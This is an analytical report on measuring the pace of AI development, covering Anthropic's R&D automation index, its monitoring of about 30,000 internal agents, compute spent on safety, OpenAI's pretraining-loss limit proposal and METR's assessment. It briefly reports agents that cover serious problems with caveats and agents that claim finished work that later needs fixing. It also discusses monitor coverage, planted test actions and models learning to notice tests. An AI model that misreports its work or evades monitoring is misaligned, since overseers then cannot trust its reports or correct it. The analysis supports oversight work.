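Tests outside the companies also show a gap between benchmarks and real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

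Research with no clear right answer seems to be harder still. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test by a team centred at Princeton, which obtained the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers from the people who wrote them. The team gave frontier agents the questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power. The people who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents had written and rejected both attempts outright.

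The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When their own automated reviews found serious problems, they mostly added caveats to their existing results. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. These are only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. But the weaknesses resemble those OpenAI's researchers described, and most would not show up in a success rate for tasks with a known outcome.

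## Anthropic's index of how much research its AI performs

OpenAI's success rates show how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them, but not how much of a laboratory's work those tasks make up. Anthropic tried to estimate that share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post published on 17 September 2026. It proposed that frontier developers measure how much of their AI research and development (R&D) is work that AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic gave its own figures for all three. It expects these figures to change if developers coordinate to slow down, so reporting them regularly could also help show whether a slowdown was real.

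### From work records to a percentage

The Anthropic R&D Automation Index measures AI's share of the company's research and development work. To build it, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records for July 2026, including Slack messages. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, of which 164 are broader headings and 378 are the narrowest subdivisions.

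Claude then investigated how Anthropic's staff did this work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels, from AL0 to AL5. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which also contains the classification OpenAI used to sort its agents' work.

| Level | Name | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up or polishing text |
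| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

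Anthropic's headline figure depends on the line between AL3 and AL4. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new way of filtering training data improves a small model. At AL3, she tells an agent to write the filter, checks it, tells the agent which tests to run and interprets the results. At AL4, she asks whether the filter helps, and the agent does most of the rest before she reviews its answer. Many real cases fall in between. Epoch AI's staff, who used the scale to rate over sixty research tasks, called this kind of rating "quite subjective".

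The final percentage also depends on how much weight each category gets. Suppose a laboratory's only work each week is fixing 90 small coding errors, which take ten minutes each, and designing 10 experiments, which take six hours each. If Claude leads all the error fixing and none of the design, it leads 50% of the categories, 90% of the tasks and 20% of the working hours. Two developers who choose different weights can therefore get very different percentages from identical work.

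### A steep rise in six months

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic measured none at AL5. By subtraction, roughly 64% was at AL3, where a person still directs the AI closely.

Some press reports did not clearly separate these levels. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that Claude "collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work, but that figure includes the work Claude leads. Others treated the 90% as all the work in which Claude takes any part, but AI also contributes at AL1 and AL2, so the total could be higher.

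The rise from under 1% to 26% is large, but a scale with discrete levels can make a small improvement look sudden. Suppose that on a finer scale, many categories would have rated 3.8 in February. A gain of 0.2 would move them all to AL4 and raise the index sharply, even though Claude had become only slightly more useful in each. Claude could also improve a great deal at work that stayed within AL3 without changing the AL4 share. The index is decent evidence that Anthropic's staff handed over more responsibility, but it doesn't measure how much more capable Claude became.

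This makes the index hard to extrapolate. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such projections depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August values gives about 51% at AL4 in February 2027. An S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of AL4 work to all other work grows by the same factor every six months, gives at least 92% for the same month.

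Both curves fit the two values equally well. The remaining work may also be the hardest to hand over, in which case both curves overestimate the pace. Even if Claude led every task, a person would still supervise and approve the results, so Claude would be some way short of building its successor alone.

### Why a share of work is not a speed

Ghaffary described the figures as the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But Anthropic's index measures how much of the work AI does, and a laboratory could give AI a quarter of its work without finishing any sooner.

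By Amdahl's law, if 26% of a fixed sequence of work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would run 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Real agents take time and their results need checking, so the actual gain would be smaller. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it did earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with wide uncertainty. Both results can be right, because the calculation relies on several assumptions that don't hold in practice.

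One assumption is that AI saves no time on the other 74% of the work. But most of that work is at AL3, where the AI already does large pieces of each task. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's R&D mainly by assisting people, and less by working fully autonomously. The table below uses invented speeds and assumes that 26% of the work is at AL4, 64% is at AL3, and the remaining 10% is no faster than before.

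| Speed of AL4 work | Speed of AL3 work | Speed of all the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Instant | Unchanged | 1.35 times |
| 5 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 5 times | 3 times | 2.7 times |

The index would be 26% in every row, so a reader who knows only the index can't tell whether a laboratory has barely sped up or nearly tripled its speed.

The limit of 1.35 also treats the 26% as a share of the time the work took before AI. Anthropic's sample came from July 2026, when AI had already shortened many tasks. Suppose Claude now leads tasks that fill 26% of the schedule, and each would have taken five times as long before AI. Then what the laboratory does in one month would previously have taken 0.74 + 0.26 × 5 = 2.04 months. Calculated this way, a 26% share sets no upper limit on the gain, because AI could have shortened the tasks by any amount.

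A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. For example, a team might complete 100 tasks a month without AI, then keep doing the same work while Claude runs 35 extra experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. Claude would then lead 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but the original 100 would take as long as before. Whether the team makes faster progress would depend on what it learns from the extra experiments.

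Some research steps also run in parallel. If preparing data takes six weeks, writing the training code takes four, and both must be ready before training starts, then automating all the coding saves no time. Halving the time for data preparation would let training start two weeks earlier, but the index could rise more from automating the coding.

Finally, faster labour doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold labour acceleration as help that is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work five times faster. Experiments also need computing power, for instance, and faster staff may just wait longer for it.

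Estimates of how much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress differ widely. Anthropic said of Claude Mythos Preview that doubling overall progress this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a labour acceleration of about 40 times, strongly disagrees, and guesses that about five times would be enough. If every doubling of labour speed has the same proportional effect, each one makes progress about 35% faster under Redwood Research's guess and about 14% faster under its reading of Anthropic's estimate. Even knowing exactly how much time Claude saves would therefore leave a large disagreement about how quickly the models improve.

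### Claude as judge of its own work

Claude rated work that it had helped to do, which is the most obvious objection to the index. Anthropic raised the difficulty of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, as well as the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Using one Claude model to investigate and another to rate should catch some mistakes, but closely related models are likely to miss the same ones. For example, an agent may confidently report that it has finished a job, and a colleague may quietly fix the result the next day. If the investigator and the evaluator both accept the agent's report, the evaluator won't catch the mistake.

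Modest errors in separating AL3 from AL4 tasks could change the headline figure considerably. If the evaluator wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4, the true AL4 share in August would be about 19%. If it wrongly demoted one in ten AL4 tasks, the true share would be about 29%. Overrating changes the figure more because there are many more AL3 tasks to misjudge. Nobody outside the company can currently tell which error is more common, and a model may not always overrate itself.

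A steady bias matters less for the trend. Even if every rating were somewhat generous, a rise from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months would still mean that something had changed. Later editions could have a bigger problem if Anthropic switches to a newer Claude model as the rater, because the index could then move even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could test for this by having the new model re-rate an old sample. It could also ask people, or another developer's model, to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers, and publish how often they agreed.

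The records also capture some kinds of work better than others. Agents produce long written logs, while a senior researcher may settle the direction of a project in a conversation that nobody writes down. If the records missed a fifth of all work, and people led all of the missing part, Claude's true share would be 21% (0.8 × 26%). The records can also understate Claude's share, since staff don't always mention that they used it. Because the sample dates from July, it would miss any tasks that people still did in February but had dropped by the summer.

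Anthropic calls the measurements prototypes, and its main response to doubts about them is to have outsiders check them. It plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like these. They could also interview staff about unrecorded work and inspect the tasks behind a sample of ratings.

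It is less certain how much of this the public would see. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but in the published version Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Having an evaluator vouch for the index, even without showing the underlying ratings, would still be better than relying on the company's word alone.

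### Overseeing 30,000 agents

Anthropic's second measurement concerns its ability to monitor its agents and intervene. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the variables as coverage (how much agent activity the monitoring reaches), latency (how quickly it works) and escalation rate (how much it sends on for further review).

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks all their actions before they take effect, usually within seconds. Agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000.

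A separate offline system examines what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts, or one or two in every thousand, for further automated review, and people review about 50 of the most serious. These figures imply that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people see roughly one in every one to two million through this route.

A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. The standard test is to plant actions that should trigger the monitor and count how many it catches. Without that detection rate, it would be hard to tell whether a fall in the number of blocked actions is good or bad news.

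These numbers help in judging pace because they show whether oversight is growing along with the agents' work, though they show little about how fast models improve. If agent activity doubled and people still reviewed 50 cases a week, the share they saw would halve. The company would then have to rely more on AI to watch AI, hire many more reviewers, or slow the agents down.

### Where the computing power goes

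The third measurement shows how Anthropic divided the computing power it used for AI R&D. Between 13 and 20 July 2026, about 6% went to safety work, which includes alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (studying their internal workings) and evaluation. For AI-driven R&D alone, the share of computing power that went to safety work was about 12%.

Safety work used 6% of Anthropic's R&D computing power that week, and 12% of the part that went to AI-driven R&D. Ghaffary's article says that between 6 and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", but the two figures are shares of different totals, and the work they cover is mainly research. Together, they imply that AI-driven R&D used no more than about half of Anthropic's R&D computing power that week, because safety work within AI-driven R&D can't exceed all safety work, so 12% of the AI-driven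 part can be at most 6% of the total.

Anthropic considers its safety figures conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous use. It also noted that safety research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model does, so a small share of computing power doesn't necessarily mean a small effort. These points are reasonable, but classifying work with two purposes is a matter of judgement, and another company could count the same project as safety work.

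One week is also a short sample. If safety work used 6 of 100 units of computing power and the company then began a training run that needed another 50, safety's share would drop to 4% without any cut in safety work. A series of such figures could show when a developer was moving resources towards capability, but only if the developer also published its total computing power. Otherwise, a company that doubled its computing power and kept the same percentages would look as though nothing had changed.

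Anthropic chose this measurement partly because outsiders may be able to check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D and could be critical to any effort to pace development. This argument is more convincing for total computing power than for how it is divided among uses. An inspector can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use from outside, but would need access to the company's systems to know whether a given chip was running safety research or training the next model.

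### Comparing one developer with another

Anthropic plans to update its figures regularly, but if other developers publish figures on the same scale, the results may not be comparable. Epoch AI's definition of the highest rating, AL5, allows "little or no human involvement", whereas Anthropic requires the AI to work without a human in the loop. If a person glances at the result before an agent deploys it, a developer following Epoch AI's wording might rate the task AL5, while Anthropic would rate it AL4. Anthropic's finding of no work at AL5 therefore partly reflects its strict definition. To make their figures comparable, developers would also have to agree on which records to sample, how to weight the categories and who does the rating.

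Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's success rates don't show which company is ahead, because OpenAI's rates cover only tasks that researchers gave to agents, while Anthropic's index also covers work that people did. In Anthropic's index, an agent can also lead a task at AL4 even if a person corrects it along the way.

The two companies also count agents differently. OpenAI counts eight-hour agent-workdays, and Anthropic's 30,000 agents running day and night would produce about 90,000 of these every day. But OpenAI reports its figure per researcher, so a comparison would require the number of researchers at Anthropic who use the platform.

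In November, OpenAI also argued against relying on this kind of measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* says that discussions of AI replacing researchers across the whole development process miss something crucial, because AI's contribution to one part, the search for better pretraining algorithms, could suddenly change the pace of progress. That search might occupy only a few of several hundred categories in an index like Anthropic's, so a breakthrough there could greatly speed up progress but hardly change the total. OpenAI proposed that developers instead compare how well their pretrained models predict text, regardless of how much of the research AI had done.

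## OpenAI's published pretraining losses

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made that proposal on 22 November 2026. With it, OpenAI published a chart of how well its pretrained models predict text, starting with GPT-3.5. Developers usually keep such figures secret because competitors could use them to judge how far along a company is. The measure requires no AI judge and no estimate of how long a task would take a person, so it avoids the main weaknesses of OpenAI's success rates and Anthropic's index. However, people want models to do more than predict text, so readers have to work out what a given value means for the things they care about.

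### What log-perplexity measures

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To score the model, researchers take a text it has never seen, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to token *xᵢ*, given all the tokens before it. *L* is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

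Suppose that a line in a program reads `return total / count`, and that the model predicts its four tokens like this:

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | 90% | 0.11 |
| `total` | 50% | 0.69 |
| `/` | 20% | 1.61 |
| `count` | 60% | 0.51 |
| **Average** | | **0.73** |

The perplexity is *e*^0.73, or about 2.1. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

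More than half of the total loss comes from the division sign, to which the model gave a low probability. A better model that gave it 40% would bring the average loss down to 0.56. Raising `return` from 90% to 99% would lower the average by only about 0.02. Loss therefore falls mostly through better predictions of the tokens that are hard to guess, and predicting them may require understanding what the program is for.

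Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, which is equivalent to building a predictor. If the model gave a token probability *p*, a program can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so the 90% token takes 0.15 bits and the 20% token takes 2.3. Better predictions therefore produce a smaller file. In his account, developers first train the best compressor they can, then use prompting, further training and reinforcement learning to draw out its latent abilities.

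OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI held this code out of the training data because a model that had memorised the test would score well without having learned anything general. Private code suits this purpose because it is much less likely than public text to appear in a large collection of web pages. Pachocki gave a more practical reason for choosing it, which is that OpenAI relies on these numbers most to judge its pretraining. He acknowledged that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. For the same reason, a model's loss on one company's code need not change at the same rate as its loss on medical papers or French novels.

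### The values and the abilities that came with them

The perplexities in this table follow from the rounded losses. The 0.73 is a reported value for a model that OpenAI has not released.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
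| Unreleased model | 0.73 | 2.08 | None given |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. Between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%. The model at 0.76 would give an average passage of 100 tokens a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 would (*e*^(0.23 × 100)).

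Similar compounding may explain why new abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. If a proof needs 100 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about one proof in 170. At 99% per step, it finishes more than one in three. To someone counting only finished proofs, this would look like a sudden new ability, though accuracy per step rose by only four percentage points.

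Pachocki's main example comes from mathematics. For more than a year, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved math problems. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. He also says strong cybersecurity abilities emerged at losses below 0.8.

It's less clear that the abilities depended on the value of the loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz asked how much of the correlation arises because everything about the models improves over time. The abilities in the table would correlate equally well with the models' release dates. Mowshowitz also quoted the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki makes much the same point and gives it as a reason to expect more surprises.

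*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have considered measures such as loss unreliable for predicting performance on tasks. The team, at Apple, did better by predicting benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, as long as the ratio of training tokens to model size stayed the same. But their method needs a benchmark that smaller models can already partly do. Pachocki is concerned with abilities for which nobody has yet written a test, so loss is the only guide available, though a rough one.

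His forecast for the next window is correspondingly vague, and almost any impressive result would fit it. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He is more specific about safety, where he expects the main current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well in this range and models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them.

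### Why reasoning gains don't show up

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concluded that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Yet Epoch AI found that scores on its capability index began rising faster in April 2024. Someone following only the loss would have thought OpenAI had stopped making progress while its models were improving rapidly.

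One reason for the mismatch is that OpenAI measures the base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, so the result doesn't reflect anything that post-training adds.

The test also leaves the model no room to think. Suppose a line of code checks that a multiplication function returns 408 when given 17 and 24. To score well, a base model has to put a high probability on "408" at once. A reasoning model could write out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and add them, but the test measures only how well a model predicts the next token of a fixed text. A model could therefore become far better at solving problems with no change in its loss.

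Pachocki lists this as a weakness of the measure, but his account of latent abilities partly answers it. GPT-4 could already reason usefully in steps, and OpenAI later trained models to do this much better. On this view, pretraining sets what is possible and later training determines how much of it users see. That may be right, but it makes loss a poor guide to when abilities will appear. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but did not release o1, its first reasoning model, until the second half of 2024. Outsiders could not have worked out from GPT-4's loss how much ability was still latent, or when OpenAI would find a way to bring it out.

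According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers raised a different doubt, that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. A perfect predictor of human code would also predict the mistakes programmers usually make. This is a good reason not to use loss to measure how far to trust a model's answers, but it matters less to Pachocki's argument, which is about what a model might be able to do.

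### Tokens, bytes and the unknown floor

Loss is an average per token, and developers use different programs, called tokenizers, to divide text into tokens. One tokenizer may treat a common phrase in code as a single token, while another splits it into three. With longer tokens, the model makes fewer predictions about the same text, but each one covers more text and is usually harder. Taylor and McCoy point out in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that these differences systematically distort comparisons of perplexity between models.

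A fairer unit is bits per byte, which spreads the total loss over the length of the raw text:

bits per byte = *L* / (*B* × ln 2)

*B* is the average number of bytes in a token. Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. Two imaginary models show how much this can matter:

| | Loss per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.91 | 3.5 | 0.375 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.361 |

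Model B has the higher loss but compresses better. It would shrink a megabyte of code to about 45 kilobytes, compared with 47 for Model A.

Microsoft could compare its pretrained model, MAI-2 Base, directly with OpenAI's models because it had permission to use OpenAI's test set and MAI-2 uses the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, announced that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on the set. In the statement, which Mowshowitz reprints, Suleyman placed the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case and suggested that other developers might need to report bits per byte on different data.

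This is so far the only such comparison between two companies. It shows that Microsoft's pretraining is not far behind OpenAI's, at least on OpenAI's code. The finished products may still differ in capability, because Microsoft's post-training could be better or worse. The pair could be a better test of Pachocki's theory than OpenAI's own series. If the theory is right, two companies' models with about the same loss and equally good post-training should have similar abilities, even though their training data and budgets differed.

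Loss also has an unknown floor. Programmers can name a variable `count` or `n`, and no amount of intelligence will tell a model which one a particular person chose. Some loss will always remain, and Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know how much. Only the part above the floor is reducible, so the meaning of a given fall depends on where the floor lies:

| Fall in loss | Share of reducible loss removed if the floor is 0.50 | If the floor is 0.65 |
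|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 16% | 24% |
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 37% | 58% |
| 0.76 to 0.70 | 23% | 55% |

If the floor is 0.50, the drop from 0.76 to 0.70 is proportionally clearly smaller than the drop from GPT-4 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.65, the two drops are almost equal in proportion, even though the earlier one is 0.15 and the later one is 0.06. Pachocki expects progress on loss to look slower as models approach the floor, while each small reduction corresponds to a larger gain in ability. If he is right, a flattening curve could mean either that pretraining has stalled or that it is going extremely well.

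### The steep fall of 2026

Two days after OpenAI published the chart, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reported METR's analysis of the 13 models. METR fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

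The factor of seven depends partly on how one draws the first trend line. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 in a little over three years, but it fell by 0.08 just between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within months of each other. In the early period, the loss therefore dropped sharply and then plateaued, with GPT-4.5 as the one exception. On Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-4.5, from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from 2026. A line through the lowest loss reached by each date would put some of the improvement a year earlier and make the change in slope smaller.

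Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about trends in AI, worried that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, since OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. A small test set is a bigger problem for drawing general conclusions than for comparing models. A few unusual projects could make up much of the text, but all the models are tested on the same passages, whether those happen to be easy or hard.

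OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many distinct tokens, so its tokens are probably somewhat longer. Without a correction, GPT-4o and later models would look slightly worse relative to GPT-4 than they are. For example, if the new tokens were 2% longer, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.93 instead of 0.91. A correction would show some progress during the plateau and make the bend less sharp, but it would not remove the fall within 2026 if OpenAI's recent models all use the same tokenizer.

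The contents of the snapshot could matter too. Newer models are trained on newer public code, which helps them predict recent programs whether or not they are more intelligent. If OpenAI's agents wrote much of the snapshot, later models that resemble those agents might predict its style especially well. Repeating the measurement on older code and on ordinary prose would show how much of the fall these effects explain.

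A LessWrong user, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), criticised METR's post for leaving out the most ordinary explanation for the fall, if it is real. According to this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then finished a model code-named Spud around March 2026. Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming together at once. With its problems solved and plenty of new computing power, the company could then train several larger models in quick succession. The user did not claim to know this was true, but called it the hypothesis to beat.

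Evidence from before the chart supports the first half of this account. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that, by Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 had used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5, whereas computing power had grown about a hundredfold with each earlier generation. Companies lacked the chips for another hundredfold increase and had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Transformer concluded that scaling had paused and would probably resume.

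OpenAI's Pachocki similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. His account matches what OpenAI's pretraining researchers said about Codex and GPT-6.2 Astra. The bend in the curve is therefore good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI sped up, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI was the reason.

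The cause affects what one should expect next. If 2026 was a year of catching up, the pace should drop back towards a longer average. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in autumn 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. Starting from the unreleased model at 0.73, the top of Pachocki's next window is 0.03 away:

| Rate assumed | Fall per year | Time from 0.73 to 0.70 |
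|---|---|---|
| METR's line since February 2026 | 0.156 | about 2 months |
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.043 | about 8 months |
| METR's line up to early 2026 | 0.022 | about 16 months |

These times are rough because the rates come from release dates, and OpenAI's staff reach each value before the public does. But the range matters to anyone who wants safety measures in place before a model enters the window.

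Pachocki thinks the pace could rise further. He says that as soon as 2027, AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, much as it did in mathematics once the models were good enough. He acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because mathematicians can check a proof by reading it, while pretraining researchers usually need experiments to test an idea, and those take time and chips. But he says people in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. A system that found several of them could lower the loss quickly even if each test took as long as before. Nobody knows whether many such ideas remain.

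### A limit tied to loss

Pachocki expects that AI will also help with alignment and monitoring, but too slowly to keep up with pretraining at full speed. He therefore proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go beyond them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the next window before anyone uses one.

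A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on dangerous abilities, which developers often discover only after building a model. A developer can measure loss throughout a training run and estimate the final value beforehand from smaller runs, so it can stop before crossing the limit.

Governments and companies have discussed limits on computing power more than any other alternative. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly right for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the chips, developers can train a better model than a cap on chips was meant to allow, but a cap on loss would still hold them to the same limit. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra, also at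 METR, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. But a cap on chips is easier to check, because measuring a loss requires access to the model.

Developers would have to agree on a unit before they could follow such a rule. Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.70 per token, and a rival's tokens are 10% longer than OpenAI's. If the rival trained to 0.70 in its own tokens, its loss would be 0.64 in OpenAI's, well below the whole range that worries Pachocki. To match OpenAI's limit, the rival would have to stop at 0.77. Measuring loss in bits per byte would solve this problem.

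Deciding who should hold the test text and what it should contain is harder. If developers have a copy, they can train on it by accident or on purpose. If only OpenAI has one, the others must hand their unreleased models to a competitor. A neutral body could keep the text secret, replace it from time to time, and run the test inside each company. The test would need many kinds of text. If it used only code, a developer could keep its model's loss above the limit by leaving code out of pretraining, then teach the model to program afterwards.

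The largest gap in a limit on pretraining loss is that it doesn't cover later training. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 at almost the same loss, so such a limit would have permitted nearly everything the company did in those years. This is presumably why Pachocki adds "other measurements", but he doesn't specify them. A rule would also have to define where pretraining ends, because developers increasingly blend the stages of training, and a company could relabel part of its pretraining.

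A shared cap would also affect companies unequally. If the limit were a loss of 0.70, OpenAI, with an unreleased model at 0.73, could lower its loss by only 0.03 before reaching it, while Microsoft, at 0.819, could lower its loss by about four times as much. Companies behind the leader might welcome the chance to catch up, but they might also suspect that the leader had chosen a level it was about to pass anyway.

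So far, nobody has accepted a limit. Altman endorsed the idea and linked it to the September 2026 White House accord, in which the companies agreed to develop safety standards. Microsoft promised to share its pretraining progress but did not commit to stopping. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal. PYMNTS noted that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters reported that he also left open what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it.

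The milestone may be harder to define than the limit, because developers can express a limit as one number, but there is no similar number for how well people understand a model. A monitor that catches 95% of planted misconduct could still miss the kinds that nobody thought to plant, and Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing tests. The limit would hardly delay anyone if developers set the milestone too low. But if nobody knows how to reach the milestone, the pause would have no end date, and each company would have a growing incentive to leave the agreement.

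## METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is advancing

OpenAI and Anthropic produced their success rates, automation index and pretraining losses themselves, and outsiders could check very little of the data behind them. METR got a closer look at Anthropic. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, it concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been a year or two earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can follow only part of the argument.

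METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. These are separate questions because a company can speed up without AI's help, by hiring well or finding a better training method, and AI can help researchers a great deal without any acceleration if the remaining problems get harder just as quickly. METR also looked for bottlenecks, since a shortage of chips, data or ideas could stop the pace from rising further.

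### Eleven weeks of access

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their combined effort equalled about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's summary of the data it received, which Mowshowitz reproduces, lists benchmark scores for internal models, past figures on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, the computing power used for training in many areas, headcount, and records crediting particular staff with particular advances. METR also saw surveys of how much AI helped each team, counts of code written, spending on agents over time, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself.

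METR conducted about fifteen interviews with key staff, within a scope agreed beforehand that excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide information that METR wanted. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR still got more access than it expected, but that it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Its estimate therefore relies on test results that Anthropic supplied.

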